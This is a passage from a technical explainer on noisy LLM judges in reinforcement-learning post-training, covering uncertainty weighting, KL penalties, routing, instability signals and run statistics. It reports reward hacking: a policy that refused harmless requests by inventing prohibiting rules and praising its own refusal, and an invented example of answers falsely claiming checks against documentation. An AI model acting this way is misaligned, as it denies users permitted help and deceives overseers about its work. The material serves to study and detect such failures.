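The specialised judge had no access to the reference answers, yet it trained the policy about as well as the checker did (95% confidence interval for the difference: −1.75 to +1.50 points). The average reward it gave stayed slightly below the policy's true accuracy throughout, so there was no sign that the policy had learned to exploit the judge.

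These results don't show that calibration was responsible. Both judges' probabilities went through the same calibration, and no run used either judge's raw probabilities or pass-or-fail verdicts. Each reward had one training run, and the difference between the two judges was within the margin of error. The researchers' own company also built the specialised judge, which was about 15 times the size of the policy.

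The judge did less well in a separate experiment on 1,758 hard problems, where the reward also gave partial credit for the steps before the first mistake. After 50 training steps, the policy scored 74.1%, against 75.3% with the answer checker. That difference could be chance, but the policy also solved fewer of its training problems (19.6% against 23.0% over the last ten training steps). The average reward was 0.73 for correct answers and 0.41 for wrong ones, a gap of 0.32, compared with 1 for the checker.

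### Giving uncertain criteria less weight

When a judge grades a response against a rubric, it may be sure about the format and unsure about the tone. Uncertainty-aware Rubric Weighting, a method that Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty*, propose, reduces the influence of the unsure verdicts:

1. Put each criterion to the judge in six equivalent wordings, at a temperature of zero, and record the share of yes votes. The majority decides the verdict.
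2. Do the same for about 2,000 criteria with known answers, and record how far each share lies from the right answer (0 or 1).
3. For a new criterion, measure how far the share lies from the judge's own verdict. The weight is (1 + the number of calibration distances at least that large) / (1 + the number of calibration criteria).
4. Divide the weights by their sum, and add up those of the criteria that the response meets.

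For example, a judge might vote six times on each of 999 calibration criteria, with all six votes correct on 700 criteria, five on 100, four on 70, three on 40 and fewer than three on the other 89. A unanimous verdict gets a weight of 1. A 5–1 verdict gets (1 + 299)/1,000 = 0.30, where 299 is the number of calibration criteria with at least one wrong vote. By the same calculation, a 4–2 verdict gets 0.20 and a 3–3 verdict 0.13. If a response passes two criteria unanimously, passes a third by 4–2 and fails a fourth unanimously, its weighted score is 2.2/3.2 = 0.69, compared with 0.75 if all four criteria counted equally.

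A unanimous verdict always gets a weight of 1, even when it is wrong, because every calibration distance is at least zero. Pan and colleagues prove that correct verdicts rarely get low weights if new judgments resemble the calibration set, but their proof doesn't limit the weight of wrong verdicts.

The weights could also reward vagueness, and a policy might learn to be ambiguous about criteria it can't meet. A response that passes three criteria unanimously and clearly fails the fourth scores 3/4 = 0.75. If it is ambiguous enough to fail the fourth by only 4–2, that criterion's weight drops to 0.2 and the score rises to 3/3.2 = 0.94.

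On fixed data, the method chose the better of two responses more often than equal weighting did in all 15 combinations of three judges and five benchmarks, by 1.5 to 13.4 percentage points. In 14 of the 15, majority voting over the six wordings with equal weights accounted for less than half of the gain. Some of the rest may come from unequal weights producing fewer ties, which were scored as half right.

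Pan and colleagues also trained two policies with GRPO for 150 steps on 2,000 chat and science prompts:

| Policy | Test | Equal weights | Uncertainty weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | Arena-Hard win rate | 61.9% | 76.5% |
| Qwen 3 8B | GPQA Diamond | 55.1% | 65.7% |
| GLM 4 9B | Arena-Hard win rate | 30.0% | 48.7% |
| GLM 4 9B | GPQA Diamond | 33.3% | 50.0% |

These gains are surprisingly large for a change in how the reward adds up verdicts. The scores have no error margins, and GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so each of its scores has a standard error of about 3.5 points, even without counting variation between training runs. Extra judge calls don't fully explain the gains, because a simpler weighting based on the judge's votes under several wordings reached 67.3% on Arena-Hard with Qwen. The experiment should be repeated over several seeds before developers rely on gains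 of this size.

### Limiting policy change where scores are uncertain

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, leave the reward alone and change the KL penalty. Each response's penalty is multiplied by the variance of its reward, σ²:

objective for one response = reward − σ² × ln(policy probability / reference probability)

The policy can move freely toward a response whose score is reliable, but it is penalised more for moving toward one whose score is uncertain. Subtracting the variance from the reward, as in the penalised mean, would lower the reward for a response with an uncertain score regardless of the policy's current position.

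If the algorithm treats the penalty as part of the reward, as Proximal Policy Optimization usually does, training settles where the objective has the same value, c, for every response:

policy probability = reference probability × exp((reward − c) / σ²)

The constant c makes the probabilities add up to 1. The paper's formula leaves c out, so under that formula, adding a point to every reward would change the policy. Suppose three responses start out equally likely and have rewards of 3, 2 and 1. If all three have a variance of 1, their final probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. Raising the first response's variance to 4 changes these to 45%, 40% and 15%, so the first response is still the most likely, but by a much smaller margin.

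In a simulated choice among three responses with known variances, ordinary optimisation produced a worse policy than the starting one 39% of the time. The variance-aware version did so 0.15% of the time. Banerjee and colleagues then trained 80 language models with each method in seven combinations of policy and grader. The final average rewards were statistically indistinguishable, but they varied less from run to run with the new penalty, with a variance 2.5 to 9 times smaller. Fewer runs ended below the untrained policy:

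| Policy and grader | Ordinary penalty | Variance-aware penalty |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, ten reward models | 29% | 5% |
| Mistral-7B, Gemini-2.0-Flash | 36% | 7% |
| Mistral-7B, Gemini-1.5-Flash (smallest relative reduction) | 48% | 41% |

This is unusually good evidence on run-level instability, because few studies train 80 policies per setting, but six of the seven combinations used noise that matched the uncertainty estimate exactly. A judge gave each text an interval for its aesthetic value, such as 40 to 70, and the training reward was a random number from that interval. The midpoint counted as the true reward, so any bias in the judge also biased the measure of success. Only the GPT-2 experiment checked the result with a separate reward model.

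The new penalty was also stronger overall. In one setting with scores from 1 to 100, the reported figures imply an average σ² of at least 17, while Banerjee and colleagues describe the ordinary penalty as having a coefficient of 1. A strong KL penalty makes runs more alike by keeping them all near the reference model. Comparing the method with a uniform penalty of the same average strength would show whether the variance estimates matter. Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary optimisation may reach a higher reward when the rewards are accurate.

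### Sending uncertain cases to a stronger grader

A fast reward model can grade most responses and pass the difficult ones to a slower, better judge. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, trained a reward model on 6,766 pairs of responses to estimate how much better one is than the other. The steps are:

1. Compare every pair of responses in the group with the reward model, which also reports how far the pair lies from its training data.
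2. If this distance is above a threshold, ask the stronger judge, DeepSeek-R1, which response is better or whether they tie.
3. Replace the reward model's estimate with a large fixed difference in favour of the judge's choice, or with zero for a tie.
4. Average each response's differences from the others to get its advantage.

The reward model can be uncertain about a pair of responses because they are close in quality, in which case people would disagree too, or because they are unlike anything in the training data. Xu and colleagues send a pair to a stronger judge only for the second kind of uncertainty, because a stronger judge can't resolve differences in taste.

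If the fixed difference in the third step corresponds to 99% confidence, it equals ln(0.99/0.01) = 4.6 on the reward model's scale, where a 70% preference equals 0.85. A mistake by the stronger judge would then weigh more than five times as much as a mistake the reward model makes with 70% confidence.

On fixed pairs, choosing by uncertainty was clearly better than choosing at random:

| Benchmark | Reward model alone | Random routing | Routing by uncertainty | DeepSeek-R1 for all pairs |
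|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (42.5% of pairs routed) | 87.3% | 89.1% | 91.6% | 92.3% |
| RM-Bench (44.1% of pairs routed) | 68.0% | 77.1% | 81.9% | 88.1% |

The judge also took longer on the uncertain pairs. On RM-Bench, routing by uncertainty took 3,007 seconds, compared with 2,615 seconds for random routing with the same number of calls.

The gains in training were much smaller. Xu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 20,000 prompts, with four responses each, using RLOO, a relative of GRPO that compares each response with the average of the others. The Arena-Hard win rate was 28.1% without routing, 28.5% when 17.5% of pairs went to the judge at random, and 29.8% when 18.3% were chosen by uncertainty. Length-corrected AlpacaEval win rates were 25.4%, 26.0% and 26.5%, in the same order. Xu and colleagues report no error margins, and sending 6.4% of pairs to the judge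 at random lowered the Arena-Hard score to 26.5%, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance. They also report no policy trained on DeepSeek-R1's verdicts alone, so it is unclear how much improvement was possible.

Once the stronger judge supplies part of the reward, it no longer counts as a trusted grader for that run, so the developer needs a different grader to check the results.

### Unfamiliar responses that are good

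A grader may be unsure about a response simply because it has seen few like it. Suppose seven responses solve a problem in the usual way and get a calibrated probability of 0.95, while the eighth solves it by an unusual method and gets 0.6. The mean is 0.91, so the unusual solution gets an advantage of −0.31 and becomes less likely. If the other seven had failed and received 0.1, the unusual solution's advantage would be +0.44. The grader's uncertainty therefore discourages new methods most on prompts that the policy can already solve.

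Zhang and colleagues similarly object that subtracting each response's uncertainty from its reward assumes the worst about every response separately, although those worst cases may be incompatible. For example, suppose a reward model was trained on too few examples to determine whether formality is good. Its scores for very formal and very informal responses are then both uncertain. If it overrates formality, the formal responses deserve lower scores, but the informal ones deserve higher scores. Subtracting a penalty from both assumes that the model overrates formality and informality at once.

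AdvPO instead finds the single plausible version of the reward model that scores the policy's responses as a whole lowest relative to a set of reference responses. In the example, a policy that wrote equal numbers of formal and informal responses would get no penalty for formality if the reference responses were neutral.

Zhang and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter policies and had GPT-4 and people compare the results:

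| Comparison | Summaries, won–lost | Dialogue, won–lost |
|---|---|---|
| Separate penalties against no uncertainty penalty | 50%–30% | 33.5%–27% |
| AdvPO against separate penalties | 67%–30% | 36%–24.5% |
| AdvPO against AdvPO without reference responses | 74%–17% | 36.5%–30.5% |

Separate penalties still beat ordinary training, so on these tasks their protection outweighed any harm from discouraging good responses. AdvPO did better still, but the last row suggests that much of its lead on summaries came from good reference responses rather than from its milder treatment of uncertainty.

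Variance-aware optimisation keeps an unfamiliar response near its original probability without lowering its reward, so a rare good method stays rare. Routing can give a good unfamiliar response full credit if the stronger judge scores it correctly. If routing is too expensive to use during training, a developer can have a trusted grader mark a sample of the low-confidence responses to see how many good ones the policy is learning to avoid.

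## Detecting instability while a run is under way

A grader's stated uncertainty can't reveal mistakes that the grader makes confidently, so a developer also has to monitor the run itself. Training software can log most of the useful signals with little overhead. These signals are more useful for detecting a change than for explaining it.

### Signals in the rewards

When the standard deviation of rewards within groups, averaged over a batch, falls, the policy usually has less to learn from. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang and colleagues tested the effect of reward variance by training four copies of a 3-billion-parameter model on Sokoban. At each step they ranked the prompts by reward variance, and each copy learned from a different quarter of the ranking. The copies trained on the two higher-variance quarters solved 21.1% and 19.5% of the puzzles, and the other two solved 10.7% and 11.0%.

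Reward variance had a rank correlation of 0.63 with task reward but only −0.14 with entropy, so an entropy plot can't replace a plot of reward variance. Part of the correlation with task reward may be automatic, because a prompt on which every attempt fails has both low reward and no variance. Neither correlation shows which signal changes first.

When the grader is noisy, a plot of the observed spread understates the loss of signal. In the worked example, the quality spread falls by three-quarters, but the observed spread falls by only half.

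Plotting groups with top marks separately from groups with bottom marks makes the share of uniform groups easier to interpret. Many groups with top marks suggest that the prompts have become too easy, and many with bottom marks that they are too hard. In *RAGEN-2*, the number of prompts with no reward variance rose as the policy improved, so a rise is not a sign of failure by itself. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), an account of failed and repaired runs on one or a few GPUs, describes a harmful rise. Almost every group becomes uniform, typically between steps 30 and 80, and learning stops although the average reward still looks healthy. Random grading errors can hide this by giving mixed rewards to groups that should have uniform ones.

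Polarisation is the share of rewards at the extremes of the scale. Mei, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning*, define it as the share of rewards that are either 0 or at least 0.99. Their policy wrote the rubrics for its own training. After each round of training, the updated policy wrote new rubrics for the next one. They deliberately kept a 30-billion-parameter model going for five rounds to see how it would fail:

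| Round | Polarisation | Average observed reward | Average score on three research benchmarks | Final entropy | Final KL | Late gradient norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.096 | 0.24 | 50.8 | 0.88 | 0.310 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.054 | 0.38 | 51.3 | 1.20 | 0.094 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.195 | 0.50 | 51.1 | 1.28 | 0.086 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 0.249 | 0.66 | 22.7 | 1.17 | 0.066 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.767 | 0.19 | (collapsed) | 1.27 | 0.055 | 0.004 |

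Polarisation more than tripled in round 3, one round before the benchmark scores fell by more than half. Nothing in the last three columns gave a comparable warning. Mei and colleagues propose stopping when polarisation exceeds both 0.15 and twice its value in the previous round. That rule stops the run after round 3. If the developer continued anyway, the limit for round 4 would be 2 × 0.195 = 0.39, and the rule would not stop the run in that round, when performance collapsed.

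The rule did less well on a 14-billion-parameter model. Polarisation rose by a factor of 2.4, from 0.026 to about 0.06, well below 0.15. Mei and colleagues report that the rule stops this run correctly, but the formula they give would not. The average benchmark score fell from 51.2 to 49.2 in the same round, so the rise in polarisation gave no advance warning. The evidence for a one-round lead therefore comes from a single run.

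The new rubrics may also have caused some of the polarisation, since a rubric with a few very specific criteria can produce more extreme scores for the same responses. The measure is useless on a pass-or-fail scale because every reward is extreme.

### Signals in the policy and the optimiser

Entropy measures how spread out the policy's choice of the next token is:

entropy = −Σ p ln p

Entropy is a sum over the possible tokens, and the plot usually shows its average over a batch. A choice between two equally likely tokens has an entropy of 0.69, while a choice between tokens with probabilities of 98% and 2% has an entropy of 0.10. Verma considers entropy the most predictive signal and recommends intervening when it stays below 0.10 for about ten steps. In the typical collapse he describes, entropy falls from about 0.4 to below 0.05 and the responses in a group become identical.

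Low entropy can also mean that the policy has learned the task. Verma lists one family of runs in which low entropy accompanied useful learning, and advises reading entropy together with validation scores. Mei and colleagues suggest a warning level of 0.70 for the lowest entropy within a round. In their 30-billion-parameter run, entropy fell below that level in each of rounds 1 to 3, but stayed above it in round 4, when the benchmark scores collapsed.

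Entropy also misses a failure that Wang and colleagues call template collapse, in which the policy's reasoning varies in wording but no longer depends on the prompt. They detect it with a matching test:

1. Take the reasoning that the policy wrote for each prompt in a batch.
2. Calculate how probable the policy finds that reasoning after each of the batch's prompts.
3. Count how often the prompt that makes it most probable is the one it was written for.

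If the reasoning depends closely on the prompt, the match is nearly always right. If the reasoning is purely generic and there are 64 prompts, the match is right about one time in 64. The test doesn't need an extra model or new responses.

In Wang and colleagues' training runs, matching accuracy fell well before the success rate did, while entropy stayed high. Across runs with different settings, the best measure based on this comparison had a rank correlation of 0.39 with the success rate, compared with −0.11 to −0.14 for entropy. That correlation still leaves many exceptions. When they kept only the best and worst attempts at each Sokoban puzzle, their measure of prompt dependence fell from 0.83 to 0.20 but the success rate rose from 12.9% to 16.8%, so an alarm based on that measure would have stopped an improving run.

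Verma suggests an initial limit of 0.5 on the KL distance from the starting model and treats a sudden spike as a sign of reward hacking or instability. However, KL also rises when a policy learns something useful, and a low value does not guarantee safety. In the table above, KL fell every round because each round started from the previous round's policy and KL was measured from there. A developer who restarts or refreshes the reference model should also keep plotting the distance from the original model.

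The gradient norm measures the size of the proposed update. Training software often caps it, commonly at 1.0, so it is better to plot the value before the cap. Spikes can precede a breakdown. A steady norm is only weak evidence that training is stable, because standard-deviation normalisation scales up the noise as real differences shrink. The KL penalty and entropy bonus also add gradients, so it helps to plot the part of the gradient that comes from the rewards separately.

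The norm may not approach zero until it is too late to save the run. In round 5 of Mei and colleagues' experiment, one very large update at step 20 ruined the policy, and the norm then fell from about 0.15 to 0.003. They attribute the drop to the four responses in each group becoming nearly identical, but entropy ended at 1.27, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. The average reward was 0.19 and polarisation was 0.767, so the drop may be better explained by groups in which every response scored zero.

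The last of these signals comes from the software. Most systems use one program to generate responses quickly and another to train the model, and the two can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token even when they use the same parameters. For each token, the ratio is

ratio = probability in training / probability in generation

*Probing RLVR Training Instability through the Lens of Objective-Level Hacking* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2026) defines the mismatch as the standard deviation of this ratio over all tokens in a step. If the programs agreed perfectly, every ratio would be 1 and the mismatch would be 0.

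The researchers trained a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, on maths problems. The mismatch between the two programs' token probabilities grew during training, even though the programs synchronised their parameters at every step. When the researchers reweighted tokens to correct for the mismatch, it grew more slowly, entropy fell more slowly and validation scores improved. Stronger clipping of individual tokens made the mismatch grow faster, while clipping whole responses did not produce the abnormal growth.

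Some developers treat mismatch as the first signal to change. The comparison by Dong and colleagues links its growth to instability but does not show that it comes first, and it covers only one model, of a kind especially prone to the problem. Mismatch may also be high from the start if the generating program uses compressed parameters to save money. With one 4-bit format, Verma found that 18.6% of the ratios fell outside 0.8 to 1.2.

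### The gap between observed and trusted reward

None of these signals measures whether the responses are getting better. For that, the developer can have the trusted grader score a sample at regular intervals and plot

gap = average observed reward − average trusted reward

Both graders must score the same responses. If one is always stricter, the gap between their average scores will never be zero, so the developer should watch how it changes. Reusing held-out prompts at each check prevents differences in prompt difficulty from shifting the gap. If the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the gap over 200 responses to different prompts has a standard error of about 0.11, and the change between two checks has a standard error of about 0.15. Smaller samples can mislead. When Verma compared models on 36 questions and then on 500, their order changed.

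The gap between reward and answer quality can widen even when the reward curve looks excellent. In round 4 of Mei and colleagues' experiment, the observed reward rose from 0.50 to 0.66 while the policy produced fluent text that was often irrelevant to the question. Verma describes a run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. He also reports a milder pattern, in which answers get longer and the reward rises but the number of correct answers stalls.

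Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, measured the gap under controlled conditions. They used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, as the "gold-standard" judge and trained smaller Qwen judges to imitate its scores from 0 to 9. They then graded three policies with the small judges and had the gold-standard judge score responses to 1,000 held-out prompts.

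By the end of training, gold-standard scores revealed severe reward hacking in every policy trained with the small judges that gave a score immediately, although most of these policies had reached the maximum observed reward. Larger judges delayed the hacking, and a KL penalty did not prevent it. Measuring agreement with the gold-standard judge on fixed responses before training would not have predicted this. Agreement was 0.88 for the largest of these judges, with 14 billion parameters, and 0.89 for an 8-billion-parameter judge that reasoned before scoring.

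With the reasoning judges, the gold-standard scores rose along with the observed reward, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. When Liu and colleagues read 100 of the Llama policy's responses, they found that it had learned to refuse harmless requests. It consistently invented a rule that prohibited the request, marked the end of its response, and then added a note praising the refusal as correct.

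The trick kept working on the gold-standard judge even after the researchers rewrote the judge's instructions to describe it. It also worked on GPT-4.1, which judged the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard and chose this policy's responses over the baseline's about 90% of the time. That result placed the 8-billion-parameter policy slightly above DeepSeek-R1.

The gap had stayed small because the gold-standard judge shared the training judge's weakness. The reasoning judges had been trained on the gold-standard judge's reasoning. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges without that reasoning, the resulting policies fooled only the judges used in training. GPT-4.1 was not used in the training, but it comes from the same developer as gpt-oss-120b.

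A trusted grader from a different developer is safer, but strong judges from different developers still make many of the same errors, so somebody should also read about 20 responses at each check. In this experiment, reading a handful would have been enough. A sudden acceleration in the trusted reward deserves as much attention as a fall.

### How much warning to expect

Verma writes that most failed runs show signs of trouble 30 to 100 steps before the reward visibly breaks. His five plots track entropy, the average and spread of the reward, KL, the gradient norm and the share of badly formatted responses. He doesn't say how many runs the 30-to-100-step range is based on or how often these signs are false alarms. The runs in his book mostly used rule-based graders, so the range may not apply to a noisy judge. The range is also measured back from when the observed reward breaks, which may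 never happen if the policy is exploiting the grader.

Elsewhere he gives a shorter warning time for a search agent, whose number of turns per task rose about 15 training steps before its reward fell. He recommends acting when this number passes 1.5 times its normal level. The 15-step estimate is based on at most four runs, one of which ended because it ran out of memory.

| Signal | Reported warning | Evidence |
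|---|---|---|
| Five plots together | 30–100 steps | Verma's experience, with no count of runs |
| Turns per task | About 15 steps | At most four runs of one search agent |
| Polarisation | One round of training | One 30-billion-parameter run, with no lead at 14 billion |
| Matching reasoning to prompts | Before the success rate fell | Small agents, mostly on games and maths |
| Training–generation mismatch | No established lead | One 30-billion-parameter model |

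Knowing an alarm's lead time is of limited use without knowing its false-alarm rate. Suppose 20 of 100 runs will collapse, and an alarm goes off in 18 of them but also in a quarter of the 80 healthy runs. Then 20 of its 38 alarms are false. A developer with logs from earlier runs can apply a proposed threshold to them and count the missed collapses and false alarms before relying on it.

False alarms also matter less if the first response is to save a checkpoint and run the tests below. This wastes far less than abandoning a good run, and the checkpoint preserves a policy to return to if the alarm is real.

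### Finding the cause

The same falling or rising curve can have several causes, which need different remedies. The following checks separate them:

1. **Regrade a stored set of responses.** Before training, the developer saves a few hundred responses with their scores. During the run, the same grader scores them again with the cache off. If the scores have moved by more than call noise can explain, the grader has changed. A provider may have updated the judge, or somebody may have edited its instructions or the code that reads its scores. The developer should fix this and return to a checkpoint from before the change.

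2. **Repeat the noise audit on fresh responses.** The call variance and the between-response variance should each be compared with their values before training. Higher call variance means that the new responses are harder to grade consistently, so more grades or a better grader may help. If only the between-response variance has fallen, the responses have become more alike in score, and harder prompts or more demanding criteria may help more.

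3. **Apply the trusted grader to the same responses.** If the gap has widened and the stored scores have not changed, the policy may be exploiting an error. The developer can read the responses with the largest gaps, look for a shared feature, and then add it to other responses to see whether their scores rise.

4. **Check the optimiser.** If the first three checks find nothing and the trusted reward is still falling, the cause probably lies in the training settings or software. Observed and trusted reward will then tend to fall together. The developer can compare the mismatch, gradient norm and KL with their earlier values, then restart from the last good checkpoint with one setting changed.

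Regrading comes first because a changed grader would distort the next two checks. The remaining checks are worth running even after one finds a fault, since a run can have two faults at once.

Verma describes an easily missed optimiser fault in which a run was stable for about 80 steps and then collapsed suddenly, because the learning rate had stayed at its peak while entropy fell. Lowering the rate gradually over the run fixed the problem. He also describes a software fault that looks like the model exploiting the grader. If training and testing wrap the prompt in different formatting, the training reward can rise while test scores fall. A high rate of badly formatted responses in testing, with none in training, reveals this fault.

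### An example dashboard

Suppose a policy learns to answer customers' questions, and a judge scores each answer from 0 to 10 with call noise of 1 point. Every 100 steps, a trusted grader scores 200 of the answers. The numbers are invented:

| | Step 100 | Step 200 | Step 300 | Step 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed reward | 5.8 | 6.6 | 7.3 | 7.9 |
| Trusted reward | 5.7 | 6.4 | 6.5 | 6.1 |
| Reward spread within groups | 2.2 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
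| Uniform groups | 0% | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| Scores of 0 or 10 | 3% | 4% | 9% | 17% |
| Entropy | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| KL from the starting model | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Gradient norm | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Training–generation mismatch | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Entropy and KL never reach Verma's limits. Mei and colleagues' polarisation rule, applied every 100 steps, doesn't trigger either. At step 400, its limit is 2 × 9% = 18%, and the observed value is 17%. The gap gives the first clear alarm, widening from 0.1 at step 100 to 0.8 at step 300. With a standard error of about 0.15, this increase is very unlikely to be chance. Suppose the developer still waits until step 400, when the gap is 1.8.

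The judge first regrades 400 stored answers. Their average score was 5.20 before training and is now 5.24. Random variation between calls to the judge affects both gradings, so the standard error of the difference is √2/√400, or 0.07. The 0.04 rise is smaller than this, so there is no sign that the judge has become more lenient.

The developer then repeats the noise audit with 100 prompts, eight answers per prompt and two grades per answer. The within mean square is 1.0 and the between mean square is 2.38, so the between-response variance is (2.38 − 1.0)/2 = 0.69 and reliability is 0.69/1.69 = 0.41. Reliability was 0.79 at step 100. Call noise has not changed, so reliability fell because the answers' scores are closer together. Lower reliability would slow learning, but random noise is unlikely to explain why the trusted reward falls while the observed reward keeps rising.

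Reading the answers with the largest gaps suggests another cause. Most of them end by claiming that the writer has checked the answer against the official documentation, which the policy has no way of doing. Only 2% of answers contained this claim at step 100. At step 400, the figures are:

| Answers | Share | Judge's average score | Trusted grader's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the claim | 60% | 8.5 | 5.6 |
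| Without the claim | 40% | 7.0 | 6.85 |

To test whether the claim itself raises the judge's scores, the developer adds it to 50 answers that lack it. Those scores rise by 1.9 points on average, while the trusted grader's scores hardly change.

The noise audit could not have found this error, because the judge rewards the claim on every call. If the claim is equally common in every group, the 1.5-point difference between answers with and without it contributes 0.6 × 0.4 × 1.5² = 0.54 to the between-response variance. That is more than three-quarters of the 0.69 that the audit counted as real differences in quality.

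The gradient norm and mismatch are steady, so the developer has no reason to suspect the optimiser. The developer changes the grading code to remove such claims before the answer reaches the judge, then repeats the test on the 50 edited answers to confirm that the extra points are gone. Training resumes from step 200, the last check before the gap opened. Some answers at that point may already contain the claim, so the developer adds its frequency to the dashboard.

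## Testing whether a new grader makes training more stable

In the example, removing the unsupported claims from the answers repaired one run. A second run with the old grading code might have gone well too, so this result doesn't show that the new code will make other runs more stable. To find out, the developer has to train several policies with each grader and compare the final policies.

### Designing the comparison

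Only the reward should differ between the runs. They should share the starting model, the prompts and their order, the number of training steps and the total cost. A developer who wants to test both a finer scale and more grades per response should vary them separately:

| Reward | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Pass or fail, one grade | The baseline |
| 0 to 10, one grade | The effect of the scale |
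| Pass or fail, majority of three grades | The effect of more grades on the same scale |
| 0 to 10, mean of three grades | Whether the two changes work together |
| Clean reward, with hardly any errors | Roughly how much a better grader could gain |
| Random reward | How much the policy changes when the reward contains no information |

The majority vote keeps the reward at pass or fail. Averaging three verdicts would also change the scale, because it would produce four possible rewards (0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1).

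Extra grades cost money that could pay for more training. Suppose that generating a response and training on it costs three times as much as one grade. A prompt with eight responses then costs 8 × (3 + 1) = 32 units with one grade per response and 8 × (3 + 3) = 48 units with three. For the same total cost, the runs with one grade can use 60 prompts per step and the runs with three grades can use 40. Comparing these runs shows whether the extra grades are worth buying. If the budget allows, it is also worth running 60 prompts with three grades, to test whether the extra grades help at all when the number of prompts stays the same.

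A new scale can also change the size of the updates, so a better result may come from the learning rate rather than the grader. The developer can try the same few learning rates with each grader, keep the best one for each, and then run the comparison with fresh seeds.

One trusted grader should score every policy on the same held-out prompts and at the same training steps. Zhang and colleagues compared ratings with true-or-false verdicts and scored all the trained policies with GPT-OSS-120B. That model belongs to the same family as one of their two training judges, so it and that judge may overrate the same kinds of answer.

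For tasks with definite answers, the clean reward can come from a checker with verified reference answers. If policies trained on the clean reward end only one point above the baseline, a better grader can't raise the final score much on that task. For the random reward, the developer can shuffle the baseline's grades among the eight responses in each group. This keeps the spread of rewards and the number of ties but removes any connection between reward and quality.

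### Measuring stability across runs

Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, proposed a set of measures that need only each run's score at regular checks. They tried them on simulated robots and Atari games, but the measures apply equally well to language models. Three of them are useful here, together with a simple count of collapses:

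- **Spread of final scores:** the interquartile range, which is the width of the interval containing the middle half of the runs.
- **Average of the worst outcomes:** the mean final score of, for example, the worst fifth of the runs. Finance calls this the conditional value at risk.
- **Largest fall from a previous best:** at each check, subtract the current score from the highest score so far, and record the largest result. A run that scores 50, 62, 70, 55 and 60 has a largest fall of 15, although it ends above where it started.
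- **Share of runs that collapse:** the developer has to define a collapse before training, for instance as a final score below the untrained model's.

Chan and colleagues advise against the standard deviation because final scores often form two clusters, one near the starting level and one near the best level. The interquartile range has a blind spot of its own. Suppose an untrained model scores 50, and ten runs with each of two graders end with these trusted scores (the numbers are invented):

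| | Old grader | New grader |
|---|---|---|
| Final scores | 10, 20, 68, 69, 69, 70, 70, 71, 71, 72 | 58, 60, 61, 62, 63, 64, 65, 66, 68, 69 |
| Median | 69.5 | 63.5 |
| Interquartile range | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| Average of the worst two | 15 | 59 |
| Runs that collapse | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The old grader looks more stable by interquartile range, which leaves out its collapsed runs because they make up less than a quarter of the total. The average of the worst two runs shows the collapses. The median also matters because a developer who can do several runs and discard the failures might still prefer the old grader.

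If the policy learns nothing from a grader, training can look perfectly stable because every run ends where it started. Chan and colleagues therefore divide their measures by the range of performance, from the starting score to a high percentile of later scores. They also warn that the largest drop in score depends on how often the developer checks, so the interval between checks has to be the same for every grader. Each check should also use the same number of held-out responses, because random error in the trusted scores produces drops even in a steady run.

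### How many runs are enough

In the judge experiment that Gupta and Joshi report, five of ten runs collapsed. Suppose a new grader then has no collapses in ten runs. If the grader made no difference, the five collapses would be scattered over all 20 runs by chance. Fisher's exact test counts how often they would all land among the old grader's ten:

ways to choose 5 of the old grader's 10 runs / ways to choose 5 of all 20 runs = 252 / 15,504 = 0.016

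Counting the equally extreme result in the other direction doubles this to a p-value of 0.03, which is reasonable evidence of a difference.

With three runs per grader, the most extreme result is three collapses under one grader and none under the other. If the choice of grader made no difference, three collapses in six runs would all fall under a given grader with probability 1/20, so the two-sided p-value is 0.10. Three seeds per grader therefore can't establish a difference in collapse rates at the usual 5% level. With four runs per grader, four collapses against none would give a p-value of 0.03.

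A comparison with ten runs per grader can easily miss a large effect. If half of all runs with the old grader collapse and none with the new one do, it reaches p < 0.05 only 62% of the time. With 12 runs per grader, this rises to 81%, and with 15 to 94%. If the new grader only lowers the collapse rate from 50% to 20%, the developer needs about 45 runs per grader for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A few runs without a collapse are also weak evidence that training is stable. After three such runs, the 95% upper limit on the true collapse rate is still 63%, and after ten it is 26%.

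Differences in spread are just as hard to establish. If final scores are normally distributed, one grader's standard deviation has to be about twice the other's for the difference to be significant at the 5% level with ten runs each, and more than six times with three runs each. With three runs each, a difference in average final score is significant only if it is larger than about 2.3 times the standard deviation between seeds.

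For measures without a standard test, Chan and colleagues recommend a permutation test. The developer pools the runs from both graders, randomly splits them into two new sets, and calculates the difference in the measure between the sets. After thousands of repeats, the p-value is the share of random splits with a difference at least as large as the real one. In the invented example, the average of the worst two runs improved by 44 points, but p is 0.47 because a difference that large appears whenever both collapsed runs land in the same set, which happens almost half the time.

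Testing many measures on many graders will also produce false positives. Four graders make six pairs, and comparing each pair on four measures takes 24 tests. If the graders don't differ, about one of those tests will still give a p-value below 0.05 by chance. Chan and colleagues recommend correcting for the number of tests. Choosing one comparison and one measure before training avoids most of the problem.

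Few teams can afford 45 training runs of a large model. They can run more seeds with a smaller model, but its collapse rate may not carry over to the large one, because some models train stably despite errors that make others collapse.

### A trial in which lower gradient variance was not enough

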